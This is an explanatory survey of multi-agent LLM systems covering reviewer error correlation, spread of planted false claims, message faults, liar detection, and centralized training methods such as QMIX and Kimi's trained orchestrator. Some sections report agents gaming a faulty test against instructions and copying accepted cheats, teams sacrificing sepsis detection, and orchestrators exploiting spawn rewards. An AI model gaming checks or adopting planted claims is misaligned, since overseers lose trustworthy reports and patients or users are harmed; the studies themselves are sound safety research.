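An orchestrator can check each subagent's work before using it, but its own mistakes reach every subagent it directs. Among peers, an error passes from agent to agent, often without a check that all work goes through. In both arrangements, agents that run on the same model tend to miss the same errors, so extra reviewers improve reliability much less than they would if their errors were independent.

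### One approval or two

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared two ways of screening projects when reviewers make mistakes. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if each reviewer in turn approves it. In a polyarchy, it goes ahead if any one reviewer approves it.

Suppose each reviewer independently approves good work with probability 0.8 and bad work with probability 0.3. If two reviewers must both approve, they accept 0.8² = 64 per cent of good work and 0.3² = 9 per cent of bad work. If one approval is enough, they turn work away only when both reject it, so they accept 1 − 0.2² = 96 per cent of good work and 1 − 0.7² = 51 per cent of bad work.

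The better rule depends on the stakes. Let g be the share of submitted work that is good, V the value of accepting a good piece and H the harm from accepting a bad one. Letting either reviewer approve means accepting an extra 32% of the good work and an extra 42% of the bad, so it is better when 0.32gV > 0.42(1 − g)H. If half the submissions are good, the value of accepting a good one must be more than about 1.3 times the harm from accepting a bad one. A new button colour in the shop's app might meet this condition, but a change to how the app charges customers' cards probably would not.

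An orchestrator that reviews work its subagents have already checked adds a second required approval. If peers can each merge code into a shared project, one approval is enough, so a bad change is more likely to get through as the team grows. For example, if each peer independently approves 30 per cent of bad changes, someone who can ask five peers in turn will get a bad change approved 83 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). But peers can also agree to require two approvals, so the approval rule is a separate choice from who may message whom.

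Rejection is less final for code than for an investment project, since a subagent can revise its work and try again. This makes strict checks more attractive, provided the revision fixes the fault. If a subagent submits the same bad work up to five times, and both reviewers judge it afresh each time, the chance that it gets through rises from 9 to 38 per cent.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to committees, which may judge better than one person but take more working time. With the same probabilities, three reviewers deciding by majority vote accept 90 per cent of good work and 22 per cent of bad work, which is better on both counts than a single reviewer.

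### Reviewers that share their mistakes

These gains depend on the reviewers making independent errors. If φ is the correlation between two reviewers' verdicts on bad work, both approve it with probability 0.3² + φ(0.3 × 0.7). For good work, the probability is 0.8² + φ(0.8 × 0.2).

| Correlation φ | Both must approve: good / bad work accepted | Either can approve: good / bad work accepted |
|---|---|---|
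| 0 | 64% / 9% | 96% / 51% |
| 0.39 | 70% / 17% | 90% / 43% |
| 0.9 | 78% / 28% | 82% / 32% |
| 1 | 80% / 30% | 80% / 30% |

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from the other in 1,000 pairs, and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. Kohli measured the correlation over all errors rather than separately for good and bad work, so the second row of the table is only a rough guide. If the correlation is φ, k reviewers are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes, which comes to about 2.2 for the nine models. Adding more reviewers at that correlation can't raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6 votes. The panel's majority was right on 72.0 per cent of the pairs, and the best single model on 71.8 per cent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9 per cent of the time.

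Copies of one model may be much closer to the bottom of the table. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough estimates of quantities. The errors of two estimates from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for estimates from different models. At a correlation of 0.906, estimates from thirty copies give about as much information as 1.1 independent estimates.

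It is less clear how much a designer gains by using models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer share more errors. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about three independent votes, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. The 2025 paper also reports that more accurate models share more errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

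An orchestrator that reviews its subagents' code with the same model that wrote it is therefore a weak second reviewer. Running the code is a better check because the result does not depend on the model's judgment.

### Errors at the centre and among peers

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted false claims in teams built with six popular frameworks and counted the agents that came to rely on them. In two orchestrated systems, a claim given to the orchestrator reached every agent. A claim given to a worker reached 9.7 per cent of agents in one system and 15.9 per cent in the other, because it had to get past the orchestrator to spread. In two peer-to-peer systems, where agents broadcast their messages, a claim given to the first agent spread through the team within three steps.

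In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the false claim, even though some of the frameworks included a reviewer agent. In these runs, the researchers had put the claim in the first agent's system-level instructions, which models tend to treat as authoritative, so ordinary mistakes probably spread less easily.

Xie and colleagues model this spread much as epidemiologists model an infection. Let β be the chance that reading a false claim leads an agent to adopt it, and δ the chance that an agent drops it again in a given round. A rare error grows at first if

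βρ > δ

where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which agents read which others' messages. For ten agents, ρ is 3 if nine of them exchange messages only with an orchestrator, and 9 if everyone reads everyone. The researchers' estimates of β were 0.67 for orchestrated systems and 0.37 for peers. This gives a left side of about 2.0 and 3.3, while their estimates of δ were 0 and 0.025. Agents almost never dropped a false claim, so the condition held easily in both structures. Even if agents dropped half of their false claims each round, β would have to fall below about 0.17 under an orchestrator and 0.06 among peers to stop the growth.

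Subagents are badly placed to correct an orchestrator. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that subagents generally don't see the full task, so a poor division of the work may look reasonable to each of them. Obedience can make this worse. In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, Meiklejohn (2026) summarizes a study in which agents were told to accept another agent's instructions unconditionally. GPT-5 then scored 6.3 per cent on a measure of robustness, while DeepSeek-V3, generally a weaker model, scored 70.6 per cent. Meiklejohn attributes the difference to GPT-5 following instructions more strictly, including bad ones.

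### A second path for the evidence

Two studies that deliberately damaged teams seem to disagree about hierarchies. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent faulty in each of six systems. Performance fell by 5.5 per cent in hierarchical systems, 10.5 per cent in flat ones and 23.7 per cent in chains. The faulty agent was always a worker, such as a coder or debater, so the study tested only the fault that a hierarchy handles best. It also used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now very old models.

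In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) damaged messages instead of agents by deleting them, delaying them, removing parts of them or changing their contents. The study covered more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks. Flat systems succeeded in 53.0 per cent of the faulty runs, compared with 3.3 per cent for chains and 3.2 per cent for hierarchies. These low scores are partly due to strict marking, because some tasks counted as failures if the expected evidence had not arrived, even when the answer was right.

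The "flat" system in that study was a chain with a bypass that sent the worker's evidence directly to the agent that made the decision. Its success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than the others' when a fault deleted the evidence after the bypass began, but it did almost no better when the fault struck earlier. In the study's hierarchy, a supervisor depended on one worker and one path, whereas the judge or evaluator in Huang and colleagues' hierarchies could compare several versions of an answer.

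The two results are compatible because an orchestrator resists errors when it has independent sources to compare, but is fragile when all its information arrives in one message. A second copy of the same message does not help if the fault has already altered the contents. In follow-up tests by Zhou and colleagues, fetching the evidence again from its source fixed the problem unless the fault also reached the new delivery. Changing the model recovered at most 4.5 per cent of failures, while changing to the flat layout recovered 19.3 to 27.0 per cent.

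### Many copies, one habit

If all the agents in a peer-to-peer system run on one model, that model is a single point of failure, even though there is no orchestrator that can mislead them all. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each independently make something impressive, more than half chose to build either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could communicate.

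The same uniformity can exhaust a shared resource. When Anthropic's agents had to submit jobs through a queue of limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that retried 30 times a second. In one run, the queue accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. Each agent's choice would have been sensible if the others hadn't done the same. An orchestrator that controlled the queue or a limit on requests per agent could have prevented this. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents agree on rules, but notes that this depends on the agents' prompts and their willingness to cooperate.

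### Detecting a liar

An orchestrator that relies on reports also has to notice when one of them is false. Anthropic tested this with a listener that made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not observe. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of that world, and one lied at a fixed rate. The listener had no warning that any scout might be unreliable, but the scouts' areas overlapped, so the liar's reports eventually contradicted the honest ones.

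As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept getting about 85 per cent of its decisions right, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. Newer models generally came closer to the result of a listener that excluded the liar as soon as contradictions revealed who was lying.

The test depends on overlap between subagents' work, which designers of orchestrated systems usually try to avoid because duplicate work uses extra tokens. If only the server subagent reads the database code, no other report can contradict its claims about timeouts. An orchestrator could assign a second subagent to check the few claims that matter most. Making the orchestrator more suspicious in general could do harm, because it might then dismiss a lone subagent that has the decisive fact, as groups often did in Anthropic's hidden-profile tasks.

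### One accepted cheat

Agents also learn from one another's work which rules they can break without consequence. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and report a task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test.

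When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, they could open a shared record of their teammates' code, where an automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. When the record included an accepted cheat, 94 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 4 per cent when it held only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 lone agents who read the sentence, 30 cheated. Of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not read the sentence, 4 cheated.

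Rejecting a cheat only partly prevented other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer that checked the code approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still copied it. When a cheat had been accepted, a line saying that an audit had reversed the decision reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Agents may treat the record as permission, but it also shows them a way to pass, since the cheat was the only code that did.

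Sah and Stiglitz treat each submission separately in their calculations, so a wrong approval does harm only once. In Vaid's teams, a wrong approval also made later submissions worse. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had been empty. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, which is another argument for discarding contexts between tasks.

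Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among the others, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without. Cheating neighbours were not randomly assigned, so the experiments that varied the record are better evidence of cause. On a second problem in the same networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating does not always spread.

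Warnings worked best before the check had accepted a cheat. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record left the cheat unlabelled, but 82 per cent did if it marked the cheat as accepted. A similar note in the record made almost no difference. With one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two.

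Most of these experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna. Other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid did not compare orchestrated and peer-to-peer teams, but subagents that exchange information only with an orchestrator would not see one another's cheats unless the orchestrator passed them on. An orchestrator that rejects a cheat should probably also keep it out of any shared files, though Vaid has not tested whether removing it stops the spread.

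### When safety is nobody's task

A team can also behave badly without any agent breaking a rule. Suppose the server subagent notices that its service returns any customer's orders to anyone who asks. It may assume the client handles logins, while the client subagent assumes the server does. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. People are less likely to act on a problem when others could act too.

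Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found the same pattern in orchestrated teams. A manager divided a programming task among eight coders, who could not message one another. In one task, the team built a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Doing both was impossible with the patients in the test, so the researchers could see which goal the team sacrificed.

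With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less with Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So a model's behaviour on its own, or in a team on another task, is a poor guide to how a team will behave.

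Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely to test the whole program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they had seen it. The table shows how much each change improved on the original team, averaged over the five models, and how much of that improvement those three behaviours account for.

| Change to the team | Gain in sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share accounted for by testing, discovering and fixing |
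|---|---|---|
| A single agent instead | 24.1 | 84% |
| A group chat | 12.5 | 74% |
| A safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| A safety specification | 15.2 | 6% |
| A safety lead and a specification | 31.8 | 62% |

One of the coders was the safety lead, who was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. The manager wrote the specification before dividing the work and shared it with every coder. The safety lead and the specification each helped unevenly across models and tasks, and using both was the most reliable. The specification hardly changed how often agents tested the program, so it probably just made them more cautious. Caution raises the safety score in this task, but it also means paying to treat more patients who are healthy.

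Review by dedicated reviewers, the other coders or the manager did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider safety. Telling coders to report concerns to the manager did not work reliably either, perhaps because the manager could read files but not edit them. So even with a central manager, some agent needs the task of checking the whole system and the authority to repair it.

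The evidence that diffusion of responsibility is the cause is strongest for sepsis and weaker for news. The researchers did not assign testing or fixing at random, so some other difference between the teams could explain part of the result. They also tested only Claude models. In a separate set of consulting tasks, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation raised the ethics score of a team of Opus 4.1 agents above that of the single agent.

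### What a human overseer can see

A hub gives a person one agent to question and one place to stop the work. In a team of ten subagents, it also produces far fewer messages to read than direct exchange does. None of these studies measured how well people supervise either kind of team, but they suggest what someone would miss by reading only the orchestrator's account.

Information can disappear without any sign of trouble. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of damaged messages, 20.7 per cent of the failures with complete records gave no immediate signal. The figure was 76.2 per cent when the fault removed part of a message, because the remaining text still looked valid. A correct final result can also hide errors. In 97.2 per cent of one group of successful flat runs, an agent accepted incorrect evidence.

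The orchestrator may also check work against the wrong criterion. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) reports that centralized systems tend to fail when this criterion drifts away from what the workers are doing. Peers more often stall waiting for one another or confuse their roles. To detect drift in the criterion, an overseer needs to read the criterion and some of the original work, because a report that "all checks passed" would not reveal it.

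People can get a central view without a central decision-maker. Without changing the team's structure, Xie and colleagues added a program that intercepts messages, splits them into claims and compares each with claims it has already confirmed. It prevented a planted claim from taking over the final result in at least 89 per cent of runs. One of its settings saves computation by fully checking uncertain claims only when they come from influential agents, such as those that summarize or decide. A program like this can give an overseer a searchable record of a peer-to-peer team's claims, but it can't recover a fact that no agent wrote down.

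## Training agents together so that they can act apart

An orchestrator gathers information while the agents are working. A developer can instead centralize information during training, giving the agents access to everything that any of them observes, and then have each agent act only on its own observations. This is called centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE). Agents trained together can predict one another's actions, so they can send fewer messages about what each will do. They still need to share facts that only one of them has found.

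In *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, Amato (2024) traces centralized training for decentralized execution (CTDE) to team theory, where Marschak and Radner had the idea of solving a problem for the whole team and then giving each member part of the solution. Amato knows of no formal definition of CTDE, and counts as centralized anything that agents have while learning but not while acting. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), CTDE is still the dominant way to train cooperative agents.

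### The problem in symbols

Researchers usually state a team's task as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which consists of

⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H⟩

I is the set of agents, S is the set of states the world can be in, and Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) turns state s into s′, and R(s, a) is the team's shared reward. Ωᵢ is the set of observations agent i can receive, O gives their probabilities, and H is the number of steps. For the shop's order screen, the state would include both halves of the code, an observation would be whatever a subagent reads after a tool call, and the reward might be 1 if the screen works and 0 otherwise.

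Agent i uses a policy πᵢ to choose its action aᵢ = πᵢ(hᵢ) from its own history hᵢ of actions and observations. The goal is to find the set of policies with the highest expected total reward for the team.

If every agent could observe the whole state, this would be an ordinary planning problem in which the team finds the best joint action for each state and each agent carries out its part. When each agent observes only part of the state, it needs an action for every history of observations it might have, and the best action depends on what the others do after histories it can't observe. If two agents each have two actions and two possible observations, each agent can face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 histories over three steps. Each agent then has 2⁷ = 128 possible policies, and the pair has 128² = 16,384 joint policies. Over ten steps, the pair has more than 10⁶¹⁵.

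There are better methods than listing every policy, but the problem is NEXP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. Developers therefore look for good policies rather than the best one.

### A critic that reads everything

Researchers developed the classic CTDE methods between 2017 and 2022. One family trains two kinds of network. An actor is an agent's policy, and reads only that agent's history. A critic estimates Q(h, a), the total reward the team can expect after the joint history h and the joint action a. The critic exists only during training, so it can read every agent's history. In the basic version, each step of training runs as follows:

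1. Each actor picks an action from its own history, and the environment returns the team's reward r and new observations.
2. The training program compares Q(h, a) with r + Q(h′, a′), the reward plus the critic's estimate for the next step, and adjusts the critic to narrow the gap.
3. It changes each actor's parameters in the direction Q(h, a)∇log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), which favours actions that the critic rates highly.

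At the end the developer throws the critic away and deploys the actors.

MADDPG, from 2017, applies this to continuous actions such as a steering angle. It moves each actor's output in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. It can also train agents with opposed goals by giving each its own critic.

COMA, from 2018, tackles the problem of who earned a shared reward. It replaces Q in the third step with

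Aᵢ(h, a) = Q(h, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ | hᵢ) Q(h, (a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ))

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ᵢ that agent i could have taken, and a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions, which stay fixed. The sum is a counterfactual baseline: what the team could have expected if agent i had chosen with its usual probabilities.

Suppose the server and client subagents each choose between pages and a complete list, and the team gets 10 if they match and 0 otherwise. On one run, both choose pages. The server usually chooses pages 90 per cent of the time, so its baseline is 9 and its advantage is 1. The client chooses pages only 30 per cent of the time, so its baseline is 3 and its advantage is 7. Both receive the same reward, but training strengthens the client's choice much more, because the server's was already close to certain.

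MAPPO, published in 2022, limits how far a single update can change a policy. Training maximizes the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A, where ρ is the new probability of an action divided by the old one, A is the action's advantage, and clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of an action with positive advantage from 0.50 increases this objective only until the probability reaches 0.60. All agents share one critic and often one actor network.

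### A joint value built from individual ones

The other family does without separate actors. Each agent learns a score Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) for each of its own actions and takes the action with the highest score. For this to work, the agents' separate favourites must together form the best joint action:

argmax Q(h, a) = (argmax Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ))

Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named this the individual-global-max condition.

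VDN, from 2017, meets the condition by assuming that the joint value is the sum of the agents' individual scores, Q = Q₁ + … + Qₙ. During training, the program compares this sum with the team's results and adjusts all the scores together. The sum is largest when each agent picks its own highest-scoring action, so ten agents with five actions each need to compare only 50 scores in total, instead of 9,765,625 joint actions.

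QMIX (2018) replaces the sum with a mixing network, Q = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ), which also takes the state as an input. The only restriction is that f must be monotonic (∂f/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0), so that a higher score for one agent never lowers the joint value. Non-negative weights in the network guarantee this. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares the mixing network to a manager who coordinates learning, receives only a few numbers from each agent and sends back corrections. The mixing network, too, is used only during training, and the agents act without it.

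The original paper, *QMIX* (2018), gives an example in which summing the agents' values leads to the wrong choice. One agent first chooses which of two games the pair will play. The safe game always gives a reward of 7. The other gives 8 if both agents take their second action, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. The sum that best fits the second game estimates the reward of 8 at only 6.5, so VDN picks the safe game. QMIX gets the reward of 8, because a monotonic mixture can represent a game in which each agent's second action is better whatever its partner does.

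### Why QMIX misses the 8 in a harder game

Son and colleagues tested a game in which that last condition fails. Two agents choose at the same time, without communicating, and share this payoff:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Playing A is 20 better than playing B if the partner plays A, but 12 worse if the partner plays B. A monotonic mixture ranks each agent's actions the same way whatever the partner does, so it cannot reproduce this table.

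Training then leads both agents to wrongly rank A last, because while they explore at random, A yields (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.3 on average, and B and C yield −4. With this ranking, the mixture can't give (A, A) a higher value than any other pair that includes an A, and the closest fit gives all five of these cells their average, (8 − 48)/5 = −8. After 20,000 steps of random exploration, QMIX had learned −8.08 for those five cells and almost exactly 0 for the rest. Its agents therefore choose B or C and receive 0, and VDN also missed the reward of 8.

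Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) argue in *Weighted QMIX* that QMIX misses the best joint action because it weights errors on all joint actions equally, so four cells at −12 outweigh a single 8. For this table the explanation is incomplete. A monotonic mixture could keep the 8 and put −6 everywhere else, with a total squared error of 288. That is a better fit than the values of −8 and 0 that training reached, which give 320. If each agent had four actions, equal weights would be enough to lose the 8, since the squared error would be about 518 if the mixture kept it and about 343 if it did not. Rashid and colleagues' remedy is to give less weight to joint actions whose value the mixture does not underestimate, and they prove that a suitable weighting always recovers the best joint action in an idealized setting.

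A central critic can represent the whole table, but it does not automatically help, because each actor still adapts to what its partner currently does. Playing A beats playing B only if the partner plays A with a probability above 12/32, or 0.375. Agents that start by choosing evenly among three actions play A a third of the time, which is below this threshold, so on average training makes A less likely. With only two actions, they would start at one half and learn to reach the payoff of 8. This fits Amato's account of the theory, in which critic methods are guaranteed to reach only a local optimum.

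An orchestrator that chose both actions would pick the largest of the nine payoffs. The agents could also reach it themselves if one sent the message "I will play A" and the other believed it. Joint training is meant to produce the same result without messages, but here it can fail even though neither agent has private information.

### What has replaced these methods

According to Amato, MADDPG and COMA were no longer widely used by the end of 2024, although later methods kept their ideas, and researchers often used VDN only as a baseline. MAPPO was very popular, and QPLEX, a 2021 successor to QMIX, was among the best performers. QPLEX can in principle represent any joint value that meets the individual-global-max condition.

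*Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) questions whether the monotonic restriction is needed. An unrestricted mixing network can fit the 8 perfectly and still leave the agents with the wrong favourites, because many combinations of scores reproduce the same table. The paper proves that if the agents mostly take the actions they currently rate highest, the only stable solutions are those in which their favourites form the best joint action. Under purely random exploration, training does not favour these solutions over other perfect fits. The proof covers single-step games and assumes that each agent has one clear favourite. In experiments, unrestricted QMIX found the best joint action in matrix games and did better than monotonic methods on harder benchmarks.

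### Several language models, one reward

VDN and QMIX need a score for each possible action, which is impractical when an action is a paragraph of text. Researchers working with language models have mostly adapted group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs neither action scores nor a critic. The training program runs the same task several times, rewards each run, and credits each with the difference between its reward and the group's average.

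MAGRPO extends GRPO to teams. If four joint runs by two models score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0, the average is 0.5, and everything that both models wrote in the last run gets a credit of +0.5 (which GRPO usually rescales by the spread of the rewards). The runs are compared centrally, but each model writes from its own context. *History Matters* (2026) describes two related methods that reintroduce critics: CoLLM-CC, which uses a shared critic, and CoLLM-DC, which uses separate ones. It points out that all three methods mainly train what the agents write within a fixed arrangement, and leave open which agent should do what.

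*Stronger-MAS* (2025) compares runs separately for each agent and each turn, because two runs of the same task may have produced different prompts by the second turn. On planning puzzles such as Sudoku and route-finding, joint training raised accuracy from between 14 and 47 per cent to between 96.0 and 99.5 per cent. The average gains were much smaller on coding (3.87 to 7.62 per cent) and mathematics (9.0 to 17.93 per cent). The planning puzzles are close to ideal for this kind of training because computers can generate and check any number of them, so the coding figures are probably a better guide to ordinary work. Whether agents did better with a shared policy or specialized ones depended on the task.

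A developer can also train agents with a reward that penalizes communication. Qiu, Xu and Yue (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization*, trained models on a joint reward for quality, speed and low coordination overhead. They report that the agents wrote three times as fast as a single agent and had a pass rate of 74.6 per cent on coding tests. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) describes LangMARL, which assigns credit in words and improves the agents through language instead of adjusting their numerical parameters.

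### Training only the orchestrator

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, instead trained only the orchestrator. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes an "agent swarm" in which reinforcement learning teaches the orchestrator when to delegate and how to divide the job. The subagents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model. The orchestrator stays in charge while the agents work, so this is not CTDE. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines such systems as ones in which the orchestrator creates subagents as it goes and gives each a role, a model, tools and a context.

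Moonshot fixed the subagents to avoid unstable training and unclear credit. A right answer doesn't prove that every subagent did well, and a wrong one doesn't prove that they all failed. The orchestrator instead treats their reports like any other tool result. Its reward has three parts:

r = w₁ × r_parallel + w₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The last term scores the final answer. The first rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, because otherwise it tends to fall back on doing everything itself. An orchestrator could exploit that reward by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do, so the middle term rewards subtasks that subagents complete. Moonshot reduces w₁ and w₂ to zero during training, so that by the end the reward depends only on the final answer.

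Training also limits "critical steps", which count the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent at each stage. If three subagents take 10, 12 and 30 steps after one step by the orchestrator, the stage counts as 31. Dividing the same 52 steps into 17, 17 and 18 reduces the count to 19. Adding a subagent doesn't lower the count unless it shortens the longest branch. The prompts never told the model to work in parallel, but many tasks were too large to finish otherwise. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose during training.

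| Benchmark | Single Kimi K2.5 agent | Agent swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard web research) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own swarm benchmark | 41.6% | 58.3% |

The swarm also reached a given score on WideSearch in between a third and slightly under a quarter of the time a single agent took. But much of its 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp came from easing the single agent's limited context. A single agent that discarded its history to make room scored 74.9 per cent, 3.5 points below the swarm. Moonshot also designed its own benchmark to favour parallel work. And because the table compares a swarm with a single agent, it does not show how much of the gain came from training the orchestrator and how much from having subagents.

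According to Kimi, the K2.5 swarm can have up to 100 subagents and make 1,500 tool calls. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, cites Moonshot's figures for the next version, K2.6, which raised the limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. Zhang calls Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. OpenAI and Anthropic have described how Codex and Claude Code run agents in parallel, but in the material Zhang reviewed, up to May 2026, they did not say whether they train models to coordinate. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that training agents to coordinate would replace hand-written roles and fixed numbers of subagents within a year or two. Zhang found no method that explicitly uses reinforcement learning to teach an orchestrator when to stop.

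Other developers do the reverse and train a subagent while the main model stays fixed. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes a design in which a search subagent earns a reward of 1 if the main model answers correctly from the documents the subagent supplies, and 0 otherwise. This addresses the thin reports that made the shop's orchestrator fail, because the subagent earns a reward only when the main model can use its report.

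### What a shared reward does to bias and to messages

A Dec-POMDP has one reward for the whole team, which amounts to an own-task bias λ of 1/2. Training on that reward pushes each agent's behaviour toward λ = 1/2, just as rewarding each agent for its own tests pushes it toward λ = 1. The two-division model can show how much training on the team reward achieves with and without messages.

If each agent knows only its own conditions θᵢ, its best decision is a fixed fraction k of θᵢ, and the loss per unit of variance is (1 − k)² + 2δk². Agents learn k = 1/(1 + δ) when each is trained only on its own result, and k = 1/(1 + 2δ) when they are trained on the team's result. At δ = 1, these fractions are 1/2 and 1/3. The table also gives the losses when the agents can exchange messages before deciding.

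| Reward in training | Loss without messages | Loss with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Own result only (λ = 1) | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Team's result (λ = 1/2) | 0.67 | 0.40 |

In this model, joint training makes agents that don't communicate more cautious about responding to their own conditions, which cuts the loss by 0.08. Agents still need messages, which cut the loss by 0.25 or more, because the client can't learn from training what the server found in the database today. The shared reward helps slightly more when the agents communicate, because it removes their reason to exaggerate and so makes their messages more trustworthy.

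Training agents together can replace messages whose content never changes. If every training task rewards the server and client subagents only when prices arrive in pence, both will learn to use pence, and neither has to tell the other to.

### Where joint training falls short

A shared reward reveals little about any one agent in a large team. If the contributions of n agents vary independently and by equal amounts, each accounts for only 1/n of the variation in the reward, or 1 per cent in a team of 100. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that long exchanges make this worse, because the reward may arrive many turns after the decision that mattered. COMA's baseline would isolate each contribution, but it requires a sum over every alternative action, and nobody can list every message a subagent might have written. Of the 84 works in Zhang's collection,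 only one explicitly estimates what would have happened if a particular message had been different. Moonshot avoids much of the problem by keeping the subagents fixed, but this prevents them from learning to write better reports.

Conventions can also fail with an unfamiliar partner. Rashid and colleagues describe a game in which two agents score 1 if they choose the same one of two actions and 0 if they don't. QMIX has two equally good solutions, one for each action. If separately trained teams settle on either at random, each team scores 1 every time, but a pair with one agent from each team matches only half the time on average, no better than choosing at random. Similarly, a server subagent that learned to send amounts in pence without stating the unit would mislead another developer's client that expects pounds. Penalizing messages during training may encourage this, since it discourages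 explanations that only a newcomer needs. Epoch AI's forecast is mostly about agents that come from one provider or work for one user, and is much less certain for agents from different laboratories.

Changed conditions cause similar problems. Central training usually takes place in a simulator, according to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and the agents then act in the real environment. Suppose the server and client subagents have learned to assume pages of 100 orders, and a new database allows only 50. The critic that could have compared their observations no longer exists, and agents trained to work without communicating may not report the change. An orchestrator that reads reports during the task can respond to it, but the orchestrator's training can also go out of date, for example if the developer replaces its subagents with a model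 that has different strengths.

Finally, joint training requires someone who can run all the agents together, collect each agent's observations, and choose the reward. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) warns that this may be infeasible where a system is fully distributed or its data are private. To train every agent's policy, that party must also be able to change all the models. A shop that rents its server agent from one company and its client agent from another can do none of this unless both companies cooperate, so its agents have to agree on the interface through messages that both already understand.

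## Protocols for agents from different companies

Agents from different companies are usually not trained together and do not share an orchestrator, so they need a protocol, a shared set of rules for finding one another, exchanging messages and keeping track of work. The main one is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025. With A2A, a shop's agent can hand a delivery to a carrier's agent without either company revealing how its agent works. But A2A cannot ensure that the carrier's reports are true or its promises binding, so the companies still need contracts, checks and payments.

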